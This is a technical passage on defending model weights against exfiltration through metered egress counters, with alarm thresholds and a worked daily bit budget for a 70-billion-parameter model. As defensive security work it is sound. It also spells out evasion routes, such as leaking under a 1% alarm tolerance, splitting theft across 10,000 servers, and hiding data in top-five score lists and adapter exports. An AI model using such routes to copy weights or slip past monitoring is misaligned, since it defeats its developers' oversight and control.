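The developer can also use any unexplained difference between the two counters as an alarm. To make them comparable, the ledger should record the number of bytes in each message as well as the charge in bits. Otherwise, packet headers can hide a lot of data. If a service streams 10 million tokens a day, one per packet, with 40-byte headers, the headers add up to 400 megabytes and the tokens to only 21 megabytes. Sending 100 tokens per packet cuts the headers to 4 megabytes. The gateway should write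 the headers itself, and it needs to keep a copy of each packet in case it has to resend it.

The ledger and the meter will always differ somewhat, and the developer has to decide how much difference to tolerate. If the alarm ignores differences of up to 1% on a day with 1.83 gigabytes of traffic, an intruder can send out 18 megabytes a day without setting it off, enough to take a one-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model in about 16 months. It is also a warning if the ledger shows more data than the meter, because some replies must then be leaving by a route that the meter doesn't cover.

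Matching each outgoing message to a logged request is stricter than comparing totals. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the system blocks any message without a match, so an intruder can't send extra messages and has to hide data in real replies.

Neither counter protects the weights if ordinary maintenance takes them outside the boundary. A nightly backup that includes the weight file would send out 141 gigabytes at once. The developer can leave the weights out of routine backups and keep a spare copy inside the boundary. Rinberg and colleagues point to developers' laptops and development environments as possible routes for theft, so any machine that can read the weights needs to have its output metered.

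The meters for all internal copies of the weights also have to feed into one total. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. For the 141-gigabyte file, that is 14 megabytes per server, so a daily limit of 20 megabytes on each machine would not stop the theft. If staff carry the weights to another site on an encrypted drive, as Thiergart and colleagues require for transfers above the cap, the new site needs a meter before the drive arrives. Their draft also calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the protected models.

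A meter close to the weights can be much stricter than one at the edge of the company's network. In the usage estimates in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, one image a day increases a customer's traffic about 50-fold. The paper suggests physically separating the language model's servers from the machines that send finished images or speech to users. The language model could then send a short text description to an image generator, and only that description would count against its budget.

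### A day's account for a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a small service runs a model with a 141-gigabyte weight file. In one day it sends 100,000 replies totaling 10 million tokens, along with the five most likely tokens for each position. It doesn't stream its replies, so each one has a single arrival time. Researchers also export two rank-32 adapters.

| Item | Number | Ceiling for each | Total |
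|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | 10 million | 17 bits | 21 MB |
| Top-five lists | 10 million | 125 bits | 156 MB |
| Error code and reply time | 100,000 | 17.3 bits | 0.2 MB |
| Adapter exports | 2 | 828 MB | 1,656 MB |
| Total | | | 1,833 MB |

The two adapters account for 90% of the total, and the lists carry more than seven times as much as the text. The next table shows how long a theft would take if every day were like this one and the thief could use every bit.

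| What the service sends out | Total per day | Full weights (141 GB) | One bit per parameter (8.8 GB) | Half a bit (4.4 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.83 GB | 77 days | 5 days | 2.4 days |
| No adapters | 177 MB | 795 days | 50 days | 25 days |
| No adapters or lists | 21 MB | 18 years | 411 days | 206 days |

These worst-case figures assume that an intruder replaces every token, score and adapter with stolen data. Checking the tokens against the model could reduce the text's capacity to about 0.1 megabytes a day, but the lists would still carry 156 megabytes unless the developer also checked the scores.

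To protect a one-bit copy for two years, the service could send out only 12 megabytes a day. Counted at 17 bits per token, the text alone would exceed that limit. If the gateway instead counted text at its compressed length of 1.6 bits per token, the text, error codes and reply times would use about 2.2 megabytes a day. The remaining allowance over the two years would cover eight adapters, or three if the developer planned for a half-bit copy.
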